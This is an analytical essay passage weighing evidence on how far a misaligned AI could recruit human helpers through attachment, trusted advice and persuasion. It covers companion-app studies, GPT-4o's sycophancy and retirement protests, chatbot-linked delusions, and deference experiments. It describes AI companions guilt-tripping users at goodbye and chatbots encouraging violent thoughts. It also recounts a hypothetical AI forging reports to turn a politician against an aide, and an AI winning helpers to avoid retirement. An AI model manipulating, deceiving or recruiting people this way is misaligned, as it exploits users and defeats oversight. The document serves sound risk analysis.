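| Step | What an AI can do | What it can't do without a body |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ask questions and offer confidences, true or invented | Share experiences that the two lived through together |
| Responsiveness | Answer at any hour and remember what she said | Hug her or sit with her in hospital |
| Reliance | Comfort her and help her plan a hard conversation | Mind her children or lend her a spare room |
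| Fear of loss | Warn her that it will disappear | Move out, or turn up at her door |
| Acts for its sake | Describe its distress and ask for help | Show her an injury or an empty fridge |

The parts of a human relationship that chatbots lack may affect how well they relieve loneliness. De Freitas describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. But the human pairs had briefly met in person first, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from texting a human and how much came from having met.

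### A month of conversation, and a year

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a warmer AI causes more attachment. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and participants had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks.

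On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the friendlier versions felt about 10 points more understood than those who used the colder ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Their reliance and willingness to confide were each less than 3 points higher. People were fairly willing to confide whichever version they used, with an average score of 68.

Enjoyment then fell while attachment grew. The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Participants became sadder about parting from the AI, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly version and lower with the friendliest. Using the friendlier versions for a month didn't measurably improve emotional or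 social health.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were just noise. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. The researchers estimated that the friendlier AI produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

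The friendlier versions also caused a 5-point increase in the belief that AI systems are conscious. The technician has no reason to rescue a system she thinks feels nothing, so this belief could matter more for the last step than a small rise in sadness.

In an earlier trial of similar length, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

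The researchers randomly assigned the topics, and people who discussed personal matters became slightly less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. In the British trial, by contrast, emotional topics increased reliance by about 9 points. The results are compatible because the British comparison group had to discuss politics, while people free to choose their topic could also talk about their feelings.

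A year-long study comes closer to the technician's case. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a website for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. A quarter of the 439 had stopped using it. The most intensive users at the start were the most likely to have continued, and they now confided in it more. Heavier users tended to spend less time with other people and to have lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think the chatbot displaces human company, but they measured use, time with others and wellbeing together in the second survey, so isolation could equally have led to heavier use. Few of the relationships were intense. Users often called the chatbot a supportive companion, but under 4% of descriptions in either survey were of a romantic or intimate partner.

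### Guilt at the goodbye

Some companion apps already respond to a user's goodbye as though it would hurt them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had an AI model play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times across six popular apps. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used tactics to delay the exit, such as making the user feel guilty or pretending to grab their arm. The sixth, a wellness app, never did this.

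The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds when the chatbot simply said goodbye, 42 seconds when it pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them, and 98 seconds when it hinted that it had one more thing to say.

The pleading therefore kept people in the chat 26 seconds longer, and guilt doesn't seem to be the reason. People's ratings of their own guilt did not account for the extra time or messages in any condition. Curiosity explained why people waited to hear the one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages, because people stayed to object. One participant answered the plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others politely repeated that they had to go.

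Few people would feel responsible for someone they had met 15 minutes earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about the technician. De Freitas hypothesizes that appeals to care will work better on users who already have a bond. This is plausible, but he leaves it for others to test.

### The model that users wanted back

The most public example of people acting to keep an AI involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model for over a year. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people much more. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

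In an explanation quoted by the technology site Futurism, OpenAI said that during training it had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The company suspected that other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, also contributed.

OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many people still found unusually warm. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Paying customers objected so strongly that OpenAI restored the model within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

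OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If that share applies to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it could be around 800,000 people. The share probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, described users as revolting again, partly because they found the model's successor cold. This time OpenAI went ahead, although software developers could still use the model through a separate service.

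Not everyone who protested was attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model, and people complain when any product they pay for disappears. But in an analysis of Reddit posts described by De Freitas, users who had treated the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for its return. The same analysis found a stronger reaction among users of Replika, a companion app, when its makers removed erotic roleplay. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

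All of this can be explained without any plan by the model. OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked, some people grew fond of GPT-4o as a result, and they asked for it back. OpenAI restored it for about six months. Similarly, viewers wrote letters in 1968 to save *Star Trek*, which the network renewed for one season and then cancelled.

The episode shows that affection for an AI can help to change a large company's decision in a day, even if nobody organises it. An AI that wanted to avoid retirement would benefit in the same way. But signing a petition or cancelling a subscription takes very little effort, and the protests failed once the company had decided to put up with the complaints.

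### Delusions and copied personas

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Another AI model labeled the messages and agreed with human judges 78% of the time, so the study's percentages are approximate.

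More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or affirmed the user, and about a fifth implied that the chatbot was sentient. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became several times more likely to express it too. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This doesn't prove that the romantic messages kept people talking, since someone who feels in love has other reasons to stay.

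One user believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Another wanted to kill people at an AI company for "killing" his AI girlfriend, and his chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for the share of cases the researchers checked in which chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts.

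A third user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another, refining it along the way. Some people share such messages. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong essay by Adele Lopez, collects Reddit posts by users who published manifestos, appeals for AI rights, and "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. A persona can spread this way without any AI intending it, just as a chain letter spreads because its words get people to copy it.

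*Slightly super persuasion will do* treats such people as proof that a superintelligence would easily find human helpers. It argues that they already act in the interest of AIs, or at least of "personas that replicate", and in ways at odds with how they behaved before. This is a fair description of some users. The person pasting the persona message was working to keep the persona going, and so were the people who published seeds.

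Such cases are weaker evidence that an AI could direct people. The user asked for the persona message before the chatbot wrote it. Other users in the logs founded a church and threatened an AI company, but neither act obviously served the chatbot's interests. People in this state would also make poor accomplices for most plans. The technician is useful only while she keeps her job and avoids suspicion, and she may fail at both once she begins to see herself as a prophet.

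It is also impossible to tell from 19 cases how common any of this is, because Moore and colleagues recruited volunteers who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best available rates. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that these rates meant 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

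Both rates could be far too high or too low. OpenAI warns that searching for rare cases produces many false positives. For example, suppose one user in 2,000 has a worrying attachment, and the detector catches 80% of these users but wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and nearly three-quarters of them would be false alarms. The psychosis rate also doesn't show what caused the psychosis. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so many people would message ChatGPT while psychotic even if chatbots never made anyone ill.

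It is less clear than sceptics suggest that these users were already vulnerable. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but that review could not have found anyone outside psychiatric care. They collected little information about the backgrounds of their own study's participants. Lopez had the impression, based on their posts, that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the people she found.

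*Slightly super persuasion will do* predicts that smarter models will affect more ordinary people, but the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doesn't support that. GPT-5 is more capable, yet clinicians working with OpenAI judged that an updated version of it gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI was assessing its own product, and Moore and colleagues still found flattery and delusions in conversations with GPT-5. Still, the comparison suggests that a model's effect on vulnerable people depends on its training as well as its capability.

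### Converts and sweethearts

People have long tried to create strong bonds on purpose, and success rates are known for a few of these attempts. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in the London area in 1979. Recruiters surrounded guests with affection, kept them busy and gave them little time alone. Around 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members two years later. These rates are far lower than many parents feared in the 1970s, when they believed the church could brainwash almost any young person who came to a weekend workshop.

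Even these rates overstate the recruiters' power over people in general, because Barker counted only people who had already agreed to come, and most people who met a recruiter did not agree. Barker also found that people who seemed lonely or inadequate were more likely to attend without joining, or to join and soon leave, than to become lasting members, so the Church was not simply collecting the weakest guests.

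Fewer than one guest in 25 stayed, but those who did gave up a great deal. Many left jobs or university to raise money on the street, and thousands married partners chosen by the Church's leader, Sun Myung Moon, sometimes people they had only just met.

Romance fraudsters usually lack the Church's advantage of meeting people in person. They court someone online for weeks or months, then describe an emergency and ask for money. In a French case that became public in January 2025, a woman gave €830,000 to fraudsters who posed as Brad Pitt and claimed to need kidney treatment. They sent her AI-made pictures of him in hospital. She was deceived about who he was, but her affection was real, and it led her to give more than a stranger could have obtained with a false invoice.

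Romance fraud is rare relative to the number of people who use the internet to meet others. In a survey of 2,028 British adults that Monica Whitty and Tom Buchanan published in 2012, 0.65% said they had been victims. That is about 13 people, and other victims may have been too ashamed to say so. In 2024, the FBI received about 17,900 complaints of romance and similar confidence fraud, or one for every 19,000 Americans, with average losses of about $37,500. Neither source counts people who stopped replying to a scammer.

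AI can already do much of the courting in a romance scam. In a small 2025 experiment by Gressel and colleagues, 22 people exchanged messages with human and AI partners for a week. At the end, 46% went along with a harmless request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The size of the gap is very uncertain with so few people, and agreeing to a harmless request is far easier than sending savings to a stranger. But AI would save fraudsters the labour of talking to each victim, as with India's digital arrests.

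### A few people, very far

Attachment has moved some people further than any argument in the persuasion experiments, but it is a poor way to influence a particular person. Suppose a company has 50 employees, each with a 0.15% chance of showing the heightened attachment that OpenAI looks for. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9985<sup>50</sup>, or about 7%, and that person may not know the password. An AI system could instead try to form a bond with the technician. If she reacted like the average participant in the British trial, she would be slightly sadder to say goodbye to it after a month of friendly conversation.

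An AI that can choose from everyone who talks to it is much more likely to find someone willing to help it than one that depends on a single person. If OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million attached users is roughly right, and one in 1,000 of them would commit a crime to save the chatbot (an invented rate, since nobody has measured it), that would be 1,200 people. Whether they could give an AI any power would depend on their jobs and whether they could keep a secret.

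## Trusted advice: influence without an effort to convince

Most people who use AI at work feel no particular affection for it, but they often follow its suggestions because they are usually good. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay that focuses on AI in government, argues that this deference could give an AI more influence than any sales pitch. The essay imagines AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. People would have good reason to believe almost everything such an AI told them, so the danger is that they would also believe its occasional false claims.

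In the essay's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to turn against a longtime aide. The politician has learned to listen to the AI because he once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells him that the aide is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the aide has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes a report with graphs showing that the aide's foreign policy advice was poor, and voters send angry emails about an issue the aide told him to ignore. The AI fabricated the report, and some of the emails are fake. When the politician asks for evidence in the aide's favour, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

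### Why stop checking?

The clerk's rule for deciding which invoices to check also works for advice. Suppose the technician's AI system has diagnosed 400 faults, all correctly. A standard estimate of the chance that its next diagnosis is wrong is 1 / (400 + 2), or about 0.25%. If a wrong diagnosis would cost the company £2,000, the expected loss from not checking is £5. Half an hour of checking would cost more than that, so the technician is right to stop checking diagnoses.

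But that doesn't justify giving the system a password. If a stolen password would cost £200,000, a 0.25% chance that the request is false means an expected loss of about £500, so she should make a ten-minute phone call to check the request first. The true chance could also be far higher than 0.25%, because the system may have had nothing to gain from misleading her about the 400 faults. Deferring to the system can make sense for routine questions, but the habit becomes dangerous when it carries over to a rare and costly one.

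The politician's sources also all trace back to the same AI, which is a further problem. Say he first thinks there is a 1% chance that the aide is disloyal, and each source is four times as likely to accuse a disloyal aide as a loyal one. Six independent accusations would multiply the odds by 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, and raise the chance to about 98%. If all six sources are repeating the AI's claim, together they multiply the odds by only four, and the chance should rise to about 4%.

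The essay suggests that an AI might not have to lie, since it could highlight some evidence and ignore the rest. But the essay says it doesn't argue for this in depth, and its own example relies partly on forgeries. It claims that an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", as when a politician who already knows that aides can be disloyal comes to distrust a loyal one. It adds that this doesn't mean an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

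### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far an honest but one-sided adviser could influence 50 professional data analysts. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions.

Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise an invented farming cooperative on whether to extend or end an advisory service for its members. The cooperative wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3–4%. To estimate the gain, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two reasonable options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, but to change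 its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the results for each decision:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
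| Farms covered | Only those using the service, or all members | 81% |

On average, the analysts' choices matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, but this overstates the agent's influence. Coin flips set the agent's preferences, so analysts who ignored it would still have matched them about half the time. A better measure is that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, its preference determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analysts would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. About 14 of those matched its preference by chance, which brings the total to 86.

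The analysts often did not resist this influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, so many probably had no opinion to begin with.

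Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. This is better evidence of influence over existing views, but it rests on few cases. If the agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 decisions, at most about 46 remain for this comparison.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The main analysis estimated an effect of 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this came from a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

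By that stage, the analysts could compare their estimate with the cooperative's 3–4% target, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the first four decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An adviser may therefore be able to influence a conclusion through the choices that lead to it, even if people judge the conclusion itself more carefully.

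Asking the analysts would have revealed little of this influence. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked for reasons often give an argument they found convincing without saying where they heard it.

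The analysts who followed the agent didn't make a mistake, because both options were reasonable. The experiment supports the essay's suggestion that one-sided evidence can be enough to influence people, but it can't show whether they would follow an agent into a bad decision. It also had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident colleague might have had the same effect.

The researchers used instructions to make the agent's preferences stronger than usual so that they could measure the effect, but an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. According to KIberblick, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Several teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, as the politician might with his six sources.

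### When the machine is wrong

Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, comes closer to testing bad advice. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, released in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always reply "I don't know". People who saw AI suggestions, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong, gave that reply much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

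These experiments show that people may defer to bad advice even when it costs them money. They can't show how often automation bias does harm in practice, because an AI that is wrong every time is very different from the ones people normally use. Quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues seemed to learn to distrust Claude when it misled them, but people have fewer chances to notice that an adviser is misleading them when the questions are hard.

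Skill does not always protect people from automation bias. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without tumour-detection software. The six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software, though six is a very small sample. In another study, which did not involve AI, estate agents relied on false asking prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted they had used their professional judgement.

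### Handing over personal decisions

People also ask chatbots for help with personal decisions, which may have no right answer to check the advice against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of everyday dilemmas, distinguishes three levels of delegation: consulting an AI adviser, letting it draft a message for review, and letting it act on the person's behalf. At the last level, the person may not see a mistake until it has done harm.

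In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto searched more than 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment", meaning too much AI influence over a user's beliefs or actions. Tech Digest reports that one in 1,300 conversations (about 1,150) showed signs of "reality distortion", in which the AI may leave the user with a less accurate view of the world.

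This rate is per conversation, and one person can have hundreds of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people hand their decisions to chatbots. It is presumably higher when people ask for personal advice, since many conversations are about code or other work. The researchers saw only the text, not what users did next. Users tended to rate disempowering conversations more highly than others, which suggests that a company training its models on ratings could accidentally encourage disempowerment, as OpenAI did with flattery.

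Obozrevatel describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 31-year-old American woman who died after she began reducing her epilepsy medication. The parents say ChatGPT supported the decision, drew up a schedule for her and told her worrying symptoms were not dangerous. These are allegations, and a single case can't show how common such advice is.

### Slow adoption, self-interest and rival advisers

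One of the three objections the essay answers is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them much. In response, the essay cites the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. It also cites a Canadian politician who campaigned against AI taking jobs, although he or perhaps his staff used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions. These examples show that officials have access to AI and that some use it, but not that they defer to it on important decisions.

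There is better evidence that heavy users can't check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that reading everything their agents produce would take even the company's non-technical staff half their working week. An AI company is not typical, but the estimate supports the essay's point that checking takes a lot of time. The essay adds that people who distrust AI will fall behind those who trust it. In the analyst experiment, the 50 people who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made serious errors. The 11 who worked without it took a median of 90 minutes, and 6 made serious errors. But those 11 had chosen to work without AI and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference.

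Another objection is that people resist beliefs that would harm them. The essay argues that they will have strong reasons to trust a useful AI whatever it claims, and that it can present almost any request as in their interest. The automation bias experiments give this some support, since penalties for wrong answers barely helped. People may also fail to notice a loss. In two of the four versions of an experimental market where AI agents traded volunteers' belongings, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. The Decoder reports that people with weaker agents got worse deals but considered them just as fair. These stakes were small, though, and no experiment here asked anyone to turn against a trusted colleague. The politician would have years of experience with the aide to weigh against the AI's claim.

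The last objection is that other people or rival AI systems would expose the lie. The essay argues that the AI may control what the politician reads, and that people often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them. Human advisers may also get fewer chances to help. Deseret News (2025) quotes a senior engineer at Anthropic who reported getting fewer questions from junior colleagues, though this is one person's impression.

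The essay argues that rival AIs might collude or never see the lie, and that if they did expose it, the politician could dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. This is conjecture, and there is some theoretical reason for hope. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows mathematically that competing advisers with different flaws can serve a user well if some weighted mix of their goals comes close to the user's own. Advisers who all share the same bias don't meet that condition, so asking several copies of one model would help little.

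Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. That could work well with an honest agent like the one in their experiment, which rarely explained why an expert might choose the other option. But a dishonest adviser could make a weak case for the other side, as the politician's AI does. The politician would therefore have to ask someone who doesn't rely on the AI, starting with the aide.

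## How many people can be moved, and how reliably

Most of Milgram's volunteers pressed the switch marked 450 volts, but fewer than one in 25 guests at the Unification Church's workshops were still members two years later. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of how easy people are to manipulate. Much of the disagreement about gullibility comes from treating three questions as one: whether an outsider can get most people to do something small, to make a large sacrifice, or to act against firmly held values.

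### Small favours

People agree to small requests more often than the person asking expects. For a 2014 paper, the psychologist Vanessa Bohns and her colleagues had students ask strangers at a university to write "pickle" in pen in a library book. The students expected fewer than three in ten to agree, but more than six in ten did.

Agreeing to a small request can also make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that about 17% of Californian householders agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety billboard on their front lawn, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small road-safety sign two weeks earlier. The groups were small, and later studies of this "foot-in-the-door" technique found much weaker effects on average.

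In both experiments, people made their requests in person. In 2017, Mahdi Roghanizad and Bohns tested how much that matters by having 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a short questionnaire, either face to face or by email. Asking in person was about 34 times as effective. Ignoring an email isn't awkward, and the recipients had good reason to distrust a link from a stranger. An AI system that can only write to strangers would therefore lack most of the advantage that politeness gives a human asking in person.

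Written requests can still benefit from *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by enrolling people in a pension unless they opt out. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who receives a nudge scores higher on the intended outcome than about 67% of those who don't. Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. Their estimate was 0.04, which lowers the 67% to 52%, and the true average effect could plausibly be zero.

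The dispute is partly about how to correct for unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided that problem by obtaining all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals had raised the share of people doing the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points on average, but those in the complete set of trials raised it by only 1.4. So nudges seem to work, but they typically change the behaviour of only one or two people in a hundred.

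So most people will do a small favour, even a slightly improper one, for someone standing next to them. There is much less evidence that clever wording alone can get most people to act.

### Large sacrifices

The US Federal Trade Commission estimated from a survey that 15.9% of American adults fell for at least one consumer fraud in 2017. That figure includes people who bought a weight-loss product that didn't do what the seller promised. Frauds that take someone's savings are much rarer. In 2024, about one American in 19,000 complained to the FBI of romance or similar confidence fraud. Even if only one victim in 50 complained, only about one American in 380 was a victim that year.

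These rates don't measure how many people would give in to a determined manipulator, because nobody knows how many the fraudsters approached. But they do suggest that people become much harder to fool as the possible loss grows.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, evolution would have made us stop listening. He says people therefore have "open vigilance", meaning that they compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and wishes them well. Mercier thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible. When people in experiments estimate a quantity and then see someone else's estimate, they typically move only about a third of the way towards it.

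Millions of people believe false rumours, which seems to contradict this, but Mercier argues that most of them don't act as if the rumours were true. In 2016, a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, but nearly everyone else who claimed to believe the rumour did nothing comparable. Mercier thinks people accept such claims easily because doing so has no consequences for them, and that they become more careful when they have to act.

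Mercier's evolutionary argument is about the average result of listening, so some people could still lose everything. Vigilance also relies on signs that a manipulator can supply. A competent AI system passes his test of competence honestly, and a person can check its motives only indirectly. The clerk who pays a false invoice may be wary of large sacrifices and still pay, because she doesn't know she is making one.

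The best evidence against Mercier is therefore that ordinary people have complied even when they had every reason to be careful. In one case, nurses were ready to give a dangerous dose because a caller posing as a doctor ordered it. But few nurses obeyed when they could easily check the order. Those who did obey were also risking a patient's health on what looked like a legitimate order, rather than knowingly giving up something of their own.

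Other evidence of strong influence is also limited. The experts who followed Anthropic's agent were choosing between two reasonable options and had nothing to lose by agreeing. People who have ruined their lives over a chatbot made real sacrifices, but they were a tiny share of its users. There is no good evidence that a stranger, human or AI, can get most people to knowingly make a large sacrifice.

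### Firm values

Party loyalty is among the firmest commitments that researchers can easily test. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

They did find exceptions. Contact long before an election could persuade people, but the effect faded before election day. Campaign contact also worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. This fits Mercier's view that people resist most when a message contradicts something they already believe. But the campaigns used leaflets, calls and brief doorstep visits, so the finding doesn't rule out larger effects from long conversations.

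AI conversations have moved party supporters, though not far. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports on the American part of the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, which recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 election. In policy-focused conversations, AI systems arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and those arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters 2.3 points towards him. Shifts this small would change few people's votes.

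Propaganda also seems to work mainly on people already inclined to agree with it. Mercier cites a study by Adena and colleagues (2015), which found that Nazi radio broadcasts increased antisemitic acts in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them where antisemitism had been weak.

Patient conversation can sometimes do better. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla found that a doorstep talk of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people in Miami for at least three months. The canvassers listened without judging and asked people about times when others had treated them unfairly. This technique, called deep canvassing, appeals to values people already hold. The canvassers softened people's attitudes, but they didn't ask anyone to do something they thought was wrong.

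It therefore seems possible to get only a small minority of people to knowingly act against their values, at least without holding them captive. Far more people will act against their values if they believe the act is lawful or necessary, and the callers who posed as police officers relied on this.

### Is it always the same people?

A 2006 study of American fraud victims for NASD, which regulated stockbrokers, suggests that different people fall for different kinds of manipulation, rather than some people being equally vulnerable to threats, bribes and false lovers. Victims of investment fraud tended to be men with above-average incomes and education, and they knew more about finance than people who had not been victims. Victims of lottery fraud were more often women with lower incomes and less education. However, the study looked at known victims, and people who report a fraud may differ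 from those who don't.

Other forms of influence also depend on people's circumstances. Many of the strangers hired for sabotage in Europe needed money, while many victims of digital arrest scams in India were well educated and had savings. Even in the petition experiments, most of the people whose opinions changed were not the ones who signed because of the AI.

There is also some evidence that certain people are easier to influence in general. Fraudsters buy and sell lists of past victims, presumably because those people are more likely to pay again. But the lists could also be valuable because they identify people who have money and answer the phone. Nobody seems to have tested the same people on persuasion, deception, payment, threats and attachment, so we don't know how much the groups vulnerable to each one overlap.

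The number of helpers an AI system could find depends partly on how much the groups of people susceptible to each method overlap. Suppose four methods each work on 1% of people. If it is the same 1%, using all four reaches no more people than using one. If the groups are independent, at least one method works on 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 3.9%, of people, and the other 96% resist all four. A system that could tell which method suited whom would then have almost four times as many potential helpers as it would with a single method.

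### Getting an answer

Outside the laboratory, an AI persuader usually has to get people's attention before it can argue with them. In 2024, Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio, tried a service that made almost 1,000 AI phone calls to voters in five minutes. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, nearly all the voters hung up within seconds, when the voice described itself as an AI volunteer.

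By 2026, several American campaigns were using chatbots to text voters. The figures below come from the organisations that ran or supplied the chatbots. CBS News reported the first two sets, and Wisconsin Public Radio reported the third.

| Sender | Texts | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi's campaign for Congress in West Virginia | 23,000 | About 400 conversations | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, a Democratic firm, across its campaigns | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 conversations | About 1.2% |
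| Defend Our Courts, in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1.1 million voters texted | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |

Tadepalli cites the 1.7% as evidence that AI persuasion works poorly outside experiments, and adds that only 10–20% of those who responded stayed for an hour or more. The 10–20% comes from a partner at Vector, who was describing people who reply to Vector's chatbots, not Parsi's campaign. He also has an interest in making the chatbots sound engaging.

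The low rates greatly reduce an AI's average effect. If 1.7% of the people who got a text had a conversation, and it moved them by ten points, as in the large British experiments of 2025, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.17 points.

The campaigns don't show that AI is worse than people at this work, since none of them compared its chatbot with texts written by humans. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the industry call political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. Parsi's chatbot also identified itself as a chatbot, and his campaign used it partly to learn what voters thought. Parsi then phoned many of those who disagreed with him.

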